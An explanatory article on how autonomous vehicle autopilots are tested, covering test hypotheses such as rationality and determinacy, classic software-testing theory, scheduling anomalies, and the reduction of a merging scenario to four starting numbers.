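# Rationality and determinism assumptions in autonomous vehicle testing: how a few tests can stand for many

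## Why can an autonomous vehicle not simply be tested in every situation?

An autonomous vehicle is steered, accelerated and braked by a computer program called the autopilot. Before it drives among other people, its makers and regulators want evidence that it drives safely, and most of that evidence comes from tests. A car can meet far more situations than anyone can test, so testers run some tests and generalise to the rest. This is sound only if the autopilot behaves consistently. The literature calls the kinds of consistency that testers rely on rationality and determinism. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, set out these assumptions in detail and checked eight openly available autopilots against them.

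Engineers would prefer to prove that an autonomous vehicle is safe. For some safety-critical systems, they can write a mathematical model and prove that it never does anything dangerous. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) consider this virtually impossible for self-driving cars, because the vehicle and its surroundings are too complex to model and because parts of the autopilot, such as perception, use artificial intelligence that engineers have to treat as a black box. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, which can expose faults but can't show that none remain.

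### What an autopilot does, and what a test consists of

An autopilot works in short cycles. In each one, it receives sensor data, typically camera images and scans from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It then computes control signals for the steering, accelerator and brakes. The car moves a little, which changes the sensor data for the next cycle. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) describes the same loop of sensor input and control output at every time step. In a simulator, a second program replaces the real world. It generates the sensor data, receives the control signals, and calculates every vehicle's position and speed at the end of the cycle.

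A modular autopilot has separate parts for perception, planning and control. Examples are Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots that come with the driving simulators Carla and LGSVL. In an end-to-end autopilot, one trained network does most or all of these tasks. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these. MILE is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into control signals. In Transfuser, InterFuser and LMDrive, the network produces a path for the next few moments, and a conventional controller converts the path into commands. LMDrive is built around a large language model, and InterFuser has an extra safety module that adjusts the planned speed to account for nearby vehicles. Most modular autopilots contain explicit formulas for how they speed up and slow down, but with an end-to-end autopilot the tester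 has to find this out by experiment.

Suppose a car on a side road has to yield as it joins a main road where another car is approaching. The car joining the main road, whose autopilot is under test, is the ego vehicle, and the car with priority is the arriving vehicle. Their routes meet at the conflict point. The ego vehicle starts 40 m before that point at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the arriving vehicle starts 60 m before it and travels at a constant 15 m/s (54 km/h). These facts make up a test case, which consists of the ego vehicle's starting state and the other vehicles' movements throughout the test.

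If neither car changes speed, both reach the conflict point after four seconds. The autopilot can brake and wait, which is a cautious policy, or accelerate and go first, which is a progress policy. A control policy is the sequence of positions and speeds that the autopilot produces in response to the test case. A scenario combines this sequence with the movements of the other vehicles, giving every vehicle's position and speed at each step. If *q* is the state of the ego vehicle and *s* is the state of everything around it, the test case is (*q*₀, *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ), the control policy is *q*₀, …, *q*ₙ, and the scenario is the sequence of pairs (*q*₀, *s*₀), …, (*q*ₙ, *s*ₙ).

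Finally, the oracle, which is a program or a rule, checks the scenario and gives a pass or fail verdict on each property the tester cares about. These properties might include whether the cars collided, whether the ego vehicle broke a traffic rule, and whether it got onto the main road or was still at the yield sign when the test ended.

The tester fixes the arriving vehicle's movements before the test starts, so the arriving vehicle will not react to the ego vehicle. This is fair here because the ego vehicle has to give way, but it would be unfair in many other traffic situations.

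### Why the tests never run out

To be realistic, the merge also needs a front vehicle, ahead on the main road, which the ego vehicle must not hit after joining. Six numbers then describe the start of the test, a distance and a speed for each of the three cars. All six are real numbers, so there are infinitely many starting positions within even one metre of road.

A tester might settle for a grid of distances from 1 to 100 m in steps of 1 m and speeds from 1 to 20 m/s in steps of 1 m/s. Each car then has 2,000 possible starting states, and the three cars together have 2,000³, or 8 billion. If every test takes 20 seconds and one machine runs them in real time, the whole set takes about 5,000 years. A thousand machines would take about five years, and the tests would cover only one junction, in one kind of weather, with one version of the software.

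In that count, the other two cars always hold their speed. If each could instead choose every second, for ten seconds, whether to brake, hold or accelerate, it would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways of moving. Together, the two cars would have about 3.5 billion combinations for each of the 8 billion starts. Roads also vary, and Li and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that routes can cross in different ways and be arbitrarily long.

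Random testing does not solve the problem, because dangerous cases are rare and some arise only under very specific conditions. Many of the defects in the 2024 study appeared only with precise combinations of vehicle positions and speeds, which random tests seldom produce. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, also states that random simulation has a very low probability of producing risky situations. Random testing tends to miss rare road layouts too. Carla's ten built-in maps contain two roundabouts in total, so randomly chosen routes will hardly ever include one.

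A large test set can also seem more thorough than it is. Li and colleagues give the example of DoppelTest, a test generator that produced 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of these accidents were distinct, and the other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect what the ego vehicle should do. Ordinary driving provides evidence even more slowly, since demonstrating safety statistically would take billions of miles.

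### Roads, tracks and simulators

A tester's control over a test case depends on where the test takes place. On a public road, the tester chooses the route but does not control the traffic. A closed course gives more control because the surrounding vehicles can follow instructions. Simulation gives the most control. The tester sets the map, the weather, and every vehicle's position and speed, and can stage near-collisions that would be too dangerous to try with people on board.

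Simulation results are only as reliable as the simulation is accurate. A simulated car may accelerate harder than any real one, or may never go fast enough to get into dangerous situations. Li and colleagues measured top speeds of between 4.0 and 6.5 m/s (14 to 23 km/h) for the four end-to-end autopilots, and warn that speeds this low can hide faults that would appear only in faster driving.

Regulators want evidence from virtual, track and real-world testing, but their requirements do not reduce the number of possible tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed global technical regulation that calls for all three kinds. The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN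 News (2026) reports that manufacturers must now ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

### Nominal conditions

One way to reduce the problem is to limit it to nominal conditions, the conditions for which developers designed the vehicle. In the framework of Li and colleagues, this means that the car has no mechanical defects and does exactly what the autopilot commands; its tyres, brakes and steering work, and nobody is attacking its systems. The roads have no temporary roadworks, their markings, signs and lights make clear who has priority, and all other road users obey the traffic rules.

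The last condition excludes other cars that break the rules, even though people do run red lights. A tester who allowed rule-breaking would have to decide how much of it a good autopilot should survive, and there is no obvious place to stop. Li and colleagues leave faults and other abnormal conditions to separate techniques, such as deliberately injecting failures into the system. A pass under nominal conditions is therefore no evidence of how the autopilot would handle a burst tyre or a driver who ignores a stop sign.

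### Blaming the autopilot for bad luck, and crediting it for good

A test method can go wrong in two ways. One is false rejection, which means failing an autopilot for a crash it could not have avoided. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s whose brakes can slow it by 6 m/s every second needs 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 m, to stop. If a test starts that car 20 m from a wall, it will hit the wall whatever the software does, so the crash is the test writer's fault.

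This happens often in practice, because many test generators search for failures by making scripted cars drive aggressively. Li and colleagues collect figures from several studies. For one method, which gave scripted cars random starting points and constant speeds, the scripted cars were to blame for all 1,109 accidents. For a tool named AV-Fuzzer, a manual analysis found them at fault in 151 of 192 accidents. On the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark on which developers compare their autopilots, the ego vehicle was not responsible for 25 of 104. These counts are a rough measure of false rejection, since they record who was at fault, and an alert driver can sometimes avoid a crash that another driver would have caused. Still, a tester who only counted crashes would have badly misjudged the autopilots.

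False acceptance is the opposite error, in which the autopilot passes a test but the pass is no evidence of good driving. For example, a car that reaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive through without stopping would pass even if its autopilot could not detect traffic lights.

The merge shows how common this can be. Li and colleagues imagine an ego vehicle that ignores traffic entirely and keeps a constant speed *v*ₑ from a distance *x*ₑ, while the arriving vehicle keeps a constant speed *v*ₐ from a distance *x*ₐ. A collision can happen only if both cars are at the same time in a critical zone that extends a distance *d* on either side of the merge point. The ego vehicle is in the zone from time (*x*ₑ − *d*)/*v*ₑ to time (*x*ₑ + *d*)/*v*ₑ, and the arriving vehicle's interval has the same form. Two intervals overlap only if their midpoints are no further apart than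 the sum of their half-lengths, which gives

|*x*ₑ/*v*ₑ − *x*ₐ/*v*ₐ| ≤ *d*/*v*ₑ + *d*/*v*ₐ.

At equal speeds this reduces to |*x*ₑ − *x*ₐ| ≤ 2*d*. With a zone of 5 m on each side, the careless car can collide only if the two starting distances differ by at most 10 m, and it passes in every other case.

If a tester drew both distances at random between 0 and 200 m, they would be within 10 m of each other in just under 10 per cent of tests. An autopilot that did not respond to traffic at all would therefore score above 90 per cent, and a longer stretch of road would raise its score further. Published figures for incidents per mile are open to the same doubt, since a car can follow another along a motorway for hours without a conflict.

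As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose using only tests that the ego vehicle will fail if it does not change its speed, such as the example with both cars four seconds from the conflict point. The oracle must also check for more than collisions, because otherwise an autopilot that stops at the yield sign and never moves again would pass.

A good test is hard enough that a careless autopilot will fail it, but a competent one can still pass. This rules out many test cases but leaves infinitely many. To reduce these to a number they can run, testers make two assumptions about the autopilot. The first, rationality, is that an autopilot that passes a hard test will also pass every easier version of it. The second, determinacy, is that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre will continue in the same way if restarted from any point in that manoeuvre.

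Common descriptions of the method call the second assumption "determinism", a word used for two different properties. One is determinacy, which is what Li and colleagues meant in 2024 when they discussed a car that starts braking from a speed it had already passed through. The other is determinism in the usual sense, where the same input always gives the same output. The 2025 paper distinguishes between the two.

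## When can a few tests stand for many?

Rationality and determinacy are test hypotheses, assumptions about the system under test that let testers generalize from the inputs they try to other inputs. Software testers needed such assumptions long before self-driving cars. Even a program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests per second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

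Any test set small enough to finish leaves most inputs untried, and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can never show the absence of bugs. But Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. The two claims are compatible because the theorem holds only under conditions that the tests themselves cannot establish.

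### Reliable and valid criteria

Goodenough and Gerhart defined two properties of a selection criterion, the rule a tester uses to pick inputs. Bougé's *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing* (1985) restates their definitions in logical notation. OK(*d*) means that the program behaves correctly on input *d*, and a set of inputs passes if OK(*d*) is true for every *d* in it. A criterion is reliable if the sets that satisfy it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one set that satisfies the criterion fails.

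If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing a single test set that meets it proves the program correct. Suppose the program passed one such set but was wrong on some input. Because the criterion is valid, the program would fail some other set that meets it, and because the criterion is reliable, the program would have failed the first set too.

Suppose a program should double a number but squares it by mistake. It gives the right answer for 0 and 2 and the wrong answer for every other number. The criterion "test either 0 or 2" is reliable but not valid, because the program always passes. "Test any one number" is valid but not reliable, because 2 passes and 3 fails. "Test any one number above 2" is both, because every such number exposes the mistake.

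The tester can only see this by knowing what the mistake is. If the program had added 1 to its input instead of squaring it, "test either 0 or 2" would have been a good criterion. If it had gone wrong only on negative numbers, "test any one number above 2" would have missed the error. Running all the code does not help either. The squaring program has one instruction, and a test with the number 2 runs it and passes. Goodenough and Gerhart gave their own examples of why running every statement, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough.

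Bougé concludes that testing, on this account, is a special kind of proof. A machine can run the tests, but somebody first has to prove that the criterion is good. The tester uses finitely many tests to draw a conclusion about every input, and there are often infinitely many, so the tester needs an assumption that is itself about infinitely many inputs.

### Uniformity and regularity

Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, argued that testers usually leave these assumptions implicit and ought to write them down. Their scheme is

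hypotheses + passed tests ⇒ correctness.

If an incorrect program passes all the tests, at least one of the hypotheses is false. Stronger hypotheses generally allow smaller test sets. Practical testing lies between assuming almost nothing, which requires trying every input, and assuming that the program is correct, which requires no tests but teaches the tester nothing.

A uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that one input can stand for its whole class. Bougé credits Weyuker and Ostrand with the idea of dividing the inputs into classes such that, if the program handles one member correctly, it handles them all. For a cinema program that should charge half price to children under 12, a tester might try the ages 7 and 30 and assume that each stands for its group. These tests would miss the fault if the program also gave the discount to 12-year-olds. The class "12 and over" would then not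 be uniform, even though everyone in it has the same price on the price list.

Under a regularity hypothesis, the tester chooses a size *k* and assumes that a program that handles every input up to size *k* correctly also handles all larger inputs correctly. Bernot and colleagues apply this to a program that inserts a number into a sorted list. One of the program's rules is that a new number goes to the front if it is no larger than the first number in the list. With a suitable limit on size, the tester has to try this rule only on lists with zero, one or two numbers after the first. The hypothesis would be false for a program that had room for only 100 numbers and lost the 101st.

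The lists still need actual numbers. A uniformity hypothesis lets the tester pick any, but a careless choice can make a test worthless. If the tester inserts 2 into a list that starts with 0, the rule about going to the front does not apply, so the test does not check that rule.

A second example from the same paper is a program that checks whether a list is sorted. A tester choosing inputs arbitrarily might pick the lists [5, 3] and [4, 2, 6]. In both, the first two numbers are in the wrong order and everything after the first number is sorted. A program that reported every list of two or more numbers as unsorted would pass both tests. To avoid this, the tester can split the inputs into four classes, according to whether the first pair is in order and whether the rest is sorted, and assume uniformity only within each class. This takes more tests but relies on a weaker hypothesis.

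Gaudel's *Testing can be formal, too* calls such assumptions selection hypotheses, because they justify selecting a finite part of the full test set. Testers also make assumptions about the oracle, which decides whether an answer is right. Bernot and colleagues illustrate this with a stack, a pile of items from which a program can read or remove only the top one. To check that two stacks are equal, a tester might compare their heights and then read and remove the items one by one.

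They then describe a faulty stack that passes this check. If exactly one item has been added since the last removal, a request for the top item returns the height of the stack instead. Suppose the tester makes one stack by adding 1, and another by adding 1, adding 2 and removing the 2. Both should contain only 1, and the check finds no difference. But if the tester then adds a 0 to each and reads the top item, the first stack returns 0 and the second returns 2. The check looked sufficient because it would be sufficient for a real stack, but the tester was trying to find out whether the program is one.

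### A machine with two states

The faulty stack went wrong because its behaviour depended on its history, through a counter that the tester couldn't see. Such hidden memory is a problem for any test of a system that runs over time, but it becomes manageable if the tester can limit the amount of memory.

A finite-state machine models a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. Testers call a test set complete if it catches every faulty implementation that meets certain assumptions. In 1978, T. S. Chow showed how to derive a finite, complete test set from a finite-state machine under two assumptions. The implementation must be deterministic, so that the same input in the same state always gives the same output and next state. It must also have no more states than a limit the tester fixes in advance.

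Suppose a lamp has one button. In its starting state, a press turns the lamp on and moves it to a second state, where another press turns it off and moves it back. The tester can always return the lamp to its starting state but cannot look inside. How many presses does it take to show that the lamp will always work correctly?

If the lamp has at most two states, three presses are enough. The tester starts from the beginning, presses three times and sees on, off, on.

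1. The first press gave "on" and the second gave "off". A deterministic lamp can't respond differently in the same state, so the lamp was in two different states, A before the first press and B before the second.
2. There are no other states, so after the second press the lamp was in either A or B.
3. The third press gave "on", which only A does, so the second press had taken the lamp back to A.

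After three observations, the tester knows the whole machine. A press in state A turns the lamp on and leads to state B, and a press in state B turns it off and leads back to state A. The tester can therefore predict the result of any later press, even the millionth.

Suppose the implementation has a hidden third state, C. A press in A gives "on" and leads to B, as before. A press in B gives "off" but leads to C. A press in C gives "on" and leaves the lamp in C. Three presses again give on, off, on, so the faulty lamp passes. On the fourth press it should go off, but it stays on, as it does on every later press. Step 2 of the argument was wrong because the lamp was in C, not A or B.

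A tester who allows for three states needs a fourth press, which catches this fault. In general, testing a lamp with at most *m* states takes *m* + 1 presses, because a lamp with *m* states can behave correctly for *m* presses and fail on the next one. No number of presses is enough for every possible lamp, so the tester has to get the limit on states from something other than the tests, such as knowledge of how the lamp was built.

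Allowing for extra states adds far more tests when a machine has several buttons than when it has one. Chow's method takes the machine through every transition in the model and then applies inputs that identify the state it has reached. If the implementation may have extra states, the tester also has to insert, between these two steps, every possible sequence of inputs whose length is at most the number of extra states. With ten buttons, each extra state makes the test set about ten times larger, so allowing for five extra states multiplies it by about 100,000.

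The argument would also fail without determinism. A lamp that randomly does not respond to one press in a hundred passes the three-press test about 97 per cent of the time. The tester could repeat the test to estimate how often the lamp fails, but could no longer deduce the fourth response from three correct ones.

### Worst-case reasoning

Regularity lets small cases stand for large ones. Engineers also use hard cases to stand for easy ones in real-time systems, where a correct result is useless if it comes too late. They work out the longest time each task can take, known as its worst-case execution time. They then show that the system meets all its deadlines if every task takes that long, and infer that it also does if some tasks finish sooner.

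Rationality is a hypothesis of this kind about autopilots. Li and colleagues argue that most methods for testing autopilots with difficult scenarios depend on it without saying so, though a test method should state its hypotheses about the system.

If a system can cope when everything takes as long as possible, it doesn't follow that it can cope when things go faster, though the inference seems obvious. Graham (1966) showed how badly this inference can fail in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*. He credited the discovery of such anomalies to a 1960 report by P. Richards.

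Graham studied a computer with several identical processors and a list of tasks. Some tasks can't start until certain others have finished. Whenever a processor becomes free, it goes through the list from the top and takes the first ready task that no other processor has started. If it finds none, it waits until another task finishes and looks again. Once a processor starts a task, it works on it until the task is finished.

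*Scheduling Anomalies*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with nine tasks, listed in numerical order. Task 1 takes 3 units of time, tasks 2 to 4 take 2 units each, tasks 5 to 8 take 4 units each, and task 9 takes 9 units. Task 9 must wait for task 1, and tasks 5 to 8 must wait for task 4.

With three processors, tasks 1, 2 and 3 start immediately. At time 2, tasks 2 and 3 finish. One of the free processors takes task 4, and the other stays idle because no other task is ready. At time 3, task 1 finishes. Tasks 5 to 8 can't start until task 4 finishes, so the only task available is the long one, task 9, which runs from time 3 to time 12. Meanwhile, the other two processors complete tasks 5 to 8 in two rounds, from time 4 to 8 and from 8 to 12. All the tasks are finished at time 12.

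The table shows what happens under the same rule if one condition becomes easier.

| Change | Task 9 starts at | Everything finishes at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 12 |
| A fourth processor | 6 | 15 |
| Every task one unit shorter | 5 | 13 |
| Tasks 5 and 6 no longer wait for task 4 | 7 | 16 |

The three changes should help, but they all make the schedule finish later. If the deadline were 12, the system would meet it in the supposed worst case but miss it in each of the easier cases.

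This happens because the scheduler makes different choices when conditions change. In the original schedule, task 9 got a processor early because tasks 5 to 8 weren't ready. With a fourth processor, task 4 starts at time 0 and finishes at time 2. Tasks 5 to 8 are then ready sooner, and because they are higher on the list, they take all the processors before task 9 gets one. Task 9, the longest, starts last, and the other processors are idle while it runs. Shorter tasks and fewer constraints have the same effect. An autopilot that chooses between waiting and going first could similarly make a worse choice in easier traffic.

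A scheduler that compared every possible schedule would not have this problem with the fourth processor, because it could leave that processor unused and still finish at time 12. But comparing every schedule takes far more computation than working down a list, so engineers use simple priority rules.

### How much worse, and how to prevent it

Graham also proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that a set of tasks finishes at time *ω* on *n* processors, and at time *ω*′ on *n*′ processors after any combination of shorter tasks, fewer constraints and a reordered list. Then

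*ω*′/*ω* ≤ 1 + (*n* − 1)/*n*′.

The proof bounds the idle time in the second schedule. Whenever a processor is idle, another is working on a task from a single chain, in which each task has to wait for the one before. These tasks had to run one after another in the first schedule too, and took at least as long there, so their total length is at most *ω*. While they run, at most *n*′ − 1 processors can be idle, so the total idle time is at most (*n*′ − 1)*ω*. The total work is at most *nω*, because *n* processors completed it in time *ω*. Adding work and idle time gives *n*′*ω*′ ≤ *nω* + (*n*′ − 1)*ω*, and dividing by *n*′*ω* gives the result.

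With three processors before and after, the limit is 5/3. An engineer who has seen the nine tasks finish at time 12 can conclude that an easier version will finish by 20, but not that it will finish by 12. A worst-case result can therefore support a guarantee if the deadline leaves enough room. Graham constructed examples that come arbitrarily close to his limit, so no smaller allowance would be safe for every set of tasks. The proof also depends on knowing exactly which rule the scheduler follows.

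These anomalies also occur on computers with a single processor. Djika, Plantec and colleagues collected 29 published examples in *Can we design a model to identify scheduling anomalies?* and sorted them into ten types, including faster processors and later deadlines. In one example, a single processor can interrupt a task to start a more urgent one. Tasks A and C each take 1 unit of time and have to finish by time 4. Task B takes 2 units and repeats every 3 units, with each run due before the next begins. C has the highest priority and A the lowest, but C has to wait for A.

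The processor runs B from time 0 to 2, A from 2 to 3, C from 3 to 4, and B again from 4 to 6, so every task is on time. If C no longer has to wait for A, C runs first, from 0 to 1, followed by B from 1 to 3 and again from 3 to 5. Removing the constraint on C therefore makes A miss its deadline, because A does not start until time 5.

Real-time systems researchers call a scheduling method sustainable if a system that meets its deadlines under the assumed conditions still meets them when conditions improve. Alan Burns and Sanjoy Baruah examined this property in a 2008 article. Researchers have to establish sustainability separately for each kind of improvement, such as shorter tasks, later deadlines or longer intervals between runs. Djika and colleagues link five of their ten types of anomaly to sustainability, but not the other five, which include those involving extra processors and looser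 ordering constraints.

The property holds for shorter tasks in some simple cases. Suppose a single processor runs independent tasks and can interrupt any of them without losing time. Each task then waits only for tasks of higher priority, so shortening those can't make it finish later.

Another way is to remove the scheduler's choices. The engineer records when and on which processor each of the nine tasks started in the original schedule, and makes the system keep to that timetable even if a processor becomes free early. If every task is then one unit shorter, the last task finishes at time 11 instead of 13. The drawback is that processors sometimes stand idle while a task that could run waits for its scheduled start.

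## How is a traffic conflict reduced to four numbers?

To apply worst-case reasoning to an autopilot, a tester has to know which traffic situation is the worst, which is unclear on an open road with many vehicles. Li and colleagues therefore narrow the possibilities to a few kinds of situation, then to three vehicles, and finally to four numbers. These steps come before they use the rationality assumption, but depend on other assumptions.

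### Three kinds of situation

Li and colleagues start from three principles in the 2024 paper. The first, locality of context, is that a road network consists of a limited number of patterns, such as merges, intersections and stretches of motorway, so a tester can examine the patterns instead of every map. The second, locality of knowledge, is that a vehicle acts only on what it can see. The third, rights-based responsibility, is that traffic rules give each vehicle a stretch of road to manage, and if every vehicle drives safely within its own stretch, the traffic as a whole is safe.

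A vista is the situation as the autopilot perceives it, made up of the ego vehicle's state, the obstacles ahead on its route, and the vehicles approaching on roads that meet that route. There are three types. A road vista has no junction in sight. In a merging vista, the ego vehicle joins a road or lane where other vehicles have priority, and in a crossing vista it drives across one. A lane change counts as one merge, and overtaking counts as two. Li and colleagues don't test road vistas separately because merging and crossing are harder and cover much of the same driving.

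The principles also limit the number of vehicles that matter. The ego vehicle can't reach anything beyond the nearest vehicle ahead of it, and on each road that meets its route, only the first vehicle to arrive matters. If the road looks empty, the autopilot has to drive as if a vehicle were just out of sight. When a hedge hides the main road beyond 30 m, for example, it should allow for a car 30 m away approaching at the speed limit.

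This describes which vehicles ought to matter. An end-to-end autopilot receives camera images that show every vehicle, and the principles don't prevent it from reacting to those that shouldn't matter.

### From single situations to whole journeys

A car might handle merges and intersections well separately, yet leave a merge too fast for the next intersection. Testing situations separately is therefore useful only if a car that is safe in each situation is also safe over the whole journey. Li and colleagues rely on a theorem to establish this.

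*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) proves an earlier version of the theorem, in which a central program coordinates all the vehicles. In each cycle, the program assigns every vehicle a free space, a stretch of its route without obstacles, and no two free spaces overlap. The proof combines two contracts. The first requires each vehicle to stay in its free space throughout the cycle if it is able to when the cycle starts. The second requires the program to find new free spaces that don't overlap, provided all vehicles stayed in their previous ones. There can then be no collision in the first cycle, and the same reasoning applies to every later one.

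*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) removed the central program. Each vehicle works out its own free space from what it can see, and must always be able to stop within it. While a vehicle is being cautious, this space ends at the yield sign or traffic light. To extend it across the junction, the vehicle must meet a clearance condition. At a yield sign, an arriving vehicle driving at the speed limit must still have room to stop after the ego vehicle has cleared the conflict. The proof shows that free spaces don't overlap under these conditions, and that the control policies keep them from overlapping at every step. Safe driving in each type of situation then implies safe driving on any route, with any number of vehicles.

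The result has several conditions:

- Junctions and merges are far enough apart that a vehicle never has more than one in view ahead.
- A vehicle's view does not shrink as it drives, and from the entrance to a junction it can see the whole junction.
- Speed limit signs are well separated, and limits do not rise on the way to a junction.
- The autopilot updates its decisions often enough. With a lowest speed limit of 5 km/h and braking at 3.4 m/s², this means at least every 200 milliseconds.

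These assumptions often fail on city streets, though Bozga and Sifakis call them mild. Two junctions can be in view at once, and a bus pulling up alongside can block a driver's view. The proof also assumes that the autopilot perceives its surroundings accurately.

The theorem is harder to apply to existing autopilots such as Apollo and LMDrive, because the proof covers only traffic in which every vehicle follows the policies that Bozga and Sifakis designed, and these autopilots do not. A tester would have to show that such an autopilot gives the same guarantees from every state it can reach in each type of situation. A finite number of tests can't show this without further assumptions, so the method also assumes rationality and determinacy.

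### Why the ego vehicle has to give way

Scripting the other drivers' movements in advance is fair only where those drivers have no duty to react to the ego vehicle. A program that chose their movements in response to the ego vehicle would remove this limit, but it would have to make the situation difficult without making it impossible. Li and colleagues consider designing such a program as complex as designing a safe autopilot.

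They avoid the problem by testing only what they call adverse scenarios, in which the ego vehicle has to give way. The other vehicles need only obey the traffic rules, so the tester can fix all their movements beforehand. This restriction leaves out little of importance under nominal conditions, because driving with priority is easy when everyone else gives way as they should. An adverse scenario is elementary if it contains a single conflict between the ego vehicle and one arriving vehicle. Elementary scenarios cover merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, and crossing an intersection with yield signs or traffic lights.

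In a merge, the script is fair only until the ego vehicle has joined the main road. After that, the arriving vehicle is behind it and has to keep its distance like any other following vehicle. In the simulations of the four end-to-end autopilots, Li and colleagues let each vehicle drive under its own autopilot, so an arriving vehicle could brake.

### The worst case

Suppose two cars start 60 m from the conflict point on a road with a speed limit of 15 m/s. One drives at the limit throughout, and the other is sometimes slower. Until the faster car reaches the conflict point, it is always at least as close to it as the slower car is. If the ego vehicle can cross ahead of the faster car, the same movements will take it safely across ahead of the slower one.

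Similarly, a stationary front vehicle leaves the ego vehicle less room than one that drives away. In the worst case, then, the arriving vehicle travels at the speed limit, *vl*, and the front vehicle doesn't move. Any other lawful movements from the same starting distances make it easier for the ego vehicle to go first.

Four numbers remain: the ego vehicle's distance *x*ₑ from the conflict point, its speed *v*ₑ, and the distances *x*ₐ and *x*_f of the arriving and front vehicles from the same point. On the grid described earlier, the 8 billion starting positions become 20 million. For each, the tester has to try one pattern of movement instead of about 3.5 billion for the other two cars.

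In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues state that any policy that is safe in the harder case is also safe in the easier one. This is true if the ego vehicle crosses first or stops and stays put, but not if it times its approach to pass just behind the arriving vehicle. Suppose the arriving vehicle starts 60 m away and travels at 15 m/s, so that it passes the conflict point after 4 seconds, and the ego vehicle gets there after 5. At 12 m/s, the arriving vehicle would also take 5 seconds and the same movements by the ego vehicle would lead to a collision, so the slower arriving vehicle is the harder case. This does not affect the conditions that Li and colleagues go on to derive, because they concern only stopping before the conflict point or crossing it first.

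### What the vehicle can do

Whether the ego vehicle can stop or go first depends on how well it brakes and accelerates. Three functions describe this:

- *B*(*v*) is the distance it needs to stop from speed *v*.
- *TA*(*x*, *v*) is the time it takes to cover distance *x* when accelerating from speed *v*.
- *VA*(*x*, *v*) is the speed it reaches by the end of that distance.

For a vehicle that always brakes at a constant rate *b* and accelerates at a constant rate *a*, school physics gives

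*B*(*v*) = *v*²/(2*b*),

*VA*(*x*, *v*) = √(*v*² + 2*ax*),

*TA*(*x*, *v*) = (*VA*(*x*, *v*) − *v*)/*a*.

Real autopilots are more complicated. A car braking steadily at Apollo's maximum rate of 6 m/s² would stop from 20 m/s in about 33 m. But Apollo increases its braking gradually and eases off before the car stops, and Li and colleagues calculate that it needs 50 m.

They could work this out from Apollo's formulas for acceleration and braking. Carla's built-in autopilot has no such formulas, so they measured its functions in simulation. To find *B*(*v*), they started the car at speed *v* with a stationary obstacle ahead and increased the distance until the car stopped without hitting it. Li and colleagues used the same procedure for the end-to-end autopilots. To find the other two functions, they let the car accelerate along a clear road for a distance *x* and recorded its time and final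 speed.

The search for *B*(*v*) ends at the first distance that is long enough. It therefore assumes that a car that can stop within 20 m will also stop if it has 30 m. This is a small version of the rationality assumption that the method is meant to examine.

The measured functions also reflect the performance the autopilot gets from the car, which may be well below what the car can do. An autopilot that brakes weakly has a large *B*(*v*), so the method gives it more room in the tests. This protects it from false rejection, but the tests then check only whether the autopilot's decisions suit its own abilities, not whether those abilities are good enough for the road.

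### The conditions for stopping and for going first

To be able to wait, the ego vehicle must be able to stop before the conflict point:

*B*(*v*ₑ) ≤ *x*ₑ.

The 2025 paper mistakenly reverses this inequality in one place, and the reversed version would select starting conditions from which the vehicle can't stop in time.

To go first, the ego vehicle must reach the conflict point no later than the arriving vehicle. It takes *TA*(*x*ₑ, *v*ₑ) to get there, and the arriving vehicle takes *x*ₐ/*vl*, so the condition is

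*x*ₐ ≥ *x̂*ₐ = *TA*(*x*ₑ, *v*ₑ) · *vl*.

The ego vehicle reaches the conflict point at speed *VA*(*x*ₑ, *v*ₑ), and it must be able to stop from that speed before it hits the front vehicle:

*x*_f ≥ *x̂*_f = *B*(*VA*(*x*ₑ, *v*ₑ)).

For a given start of the ego vehicle, Li and colleagues treat the pair (*x̂*ₐ, *x̂*_f) as the most critical test case in which the ego vehicle can still go first.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 m from the conflict point at 5 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s², and the speed limit on the main road is 15 m/s. It can stop in 5²/8, or about 3.1 m, so it has plenty of room to wait. If it accelerates instead, it reaches the conflict point at √(25 + 80), or about 10.2 m/s, after (10.2 − 5)/2, or about 2.6 seconds. The unrounded values give *x̂*ₐ ≈ 39.4 m and *x̂*_f ≈ 13.1 m.

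If the arriving vehicle starts less than 39.4 m away, the ego vehicle has to let it go first. Between 39.4 m and 60 m, the ego vehicle can go first if it accelerates. From 60 m, it can go first without accelerating, because at a steady 5 m/s it covers its 20 m in 4 seconds, the time the arriving vehicle needs for 60 m. Passing a test at this distance would therefore be a false acceptance. In general, this limit is *x̃*ₐ = (*x*ₑ/*v*ₑ) · *vl*, and Li and colleagues call tests beyond it irrelevant.

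The values depend on the autopilot. Apollo would take 2.9 seconds to cover the same 20 m from 5 m/s and would reach 9.2 m/s, according to the functions that Li and colleagues list for it. The arriving vehicle would therefore need to be at least 43.5 m away, and the front vehicle about 15 m.

### How much room the formulas leave

When the arriving vehicle starts at exactly *x̂*ₐ, both vehicles reach the conflict point at the same moment. The 2025 formula treats them as points and includes no safety margin, so real cars would collide.

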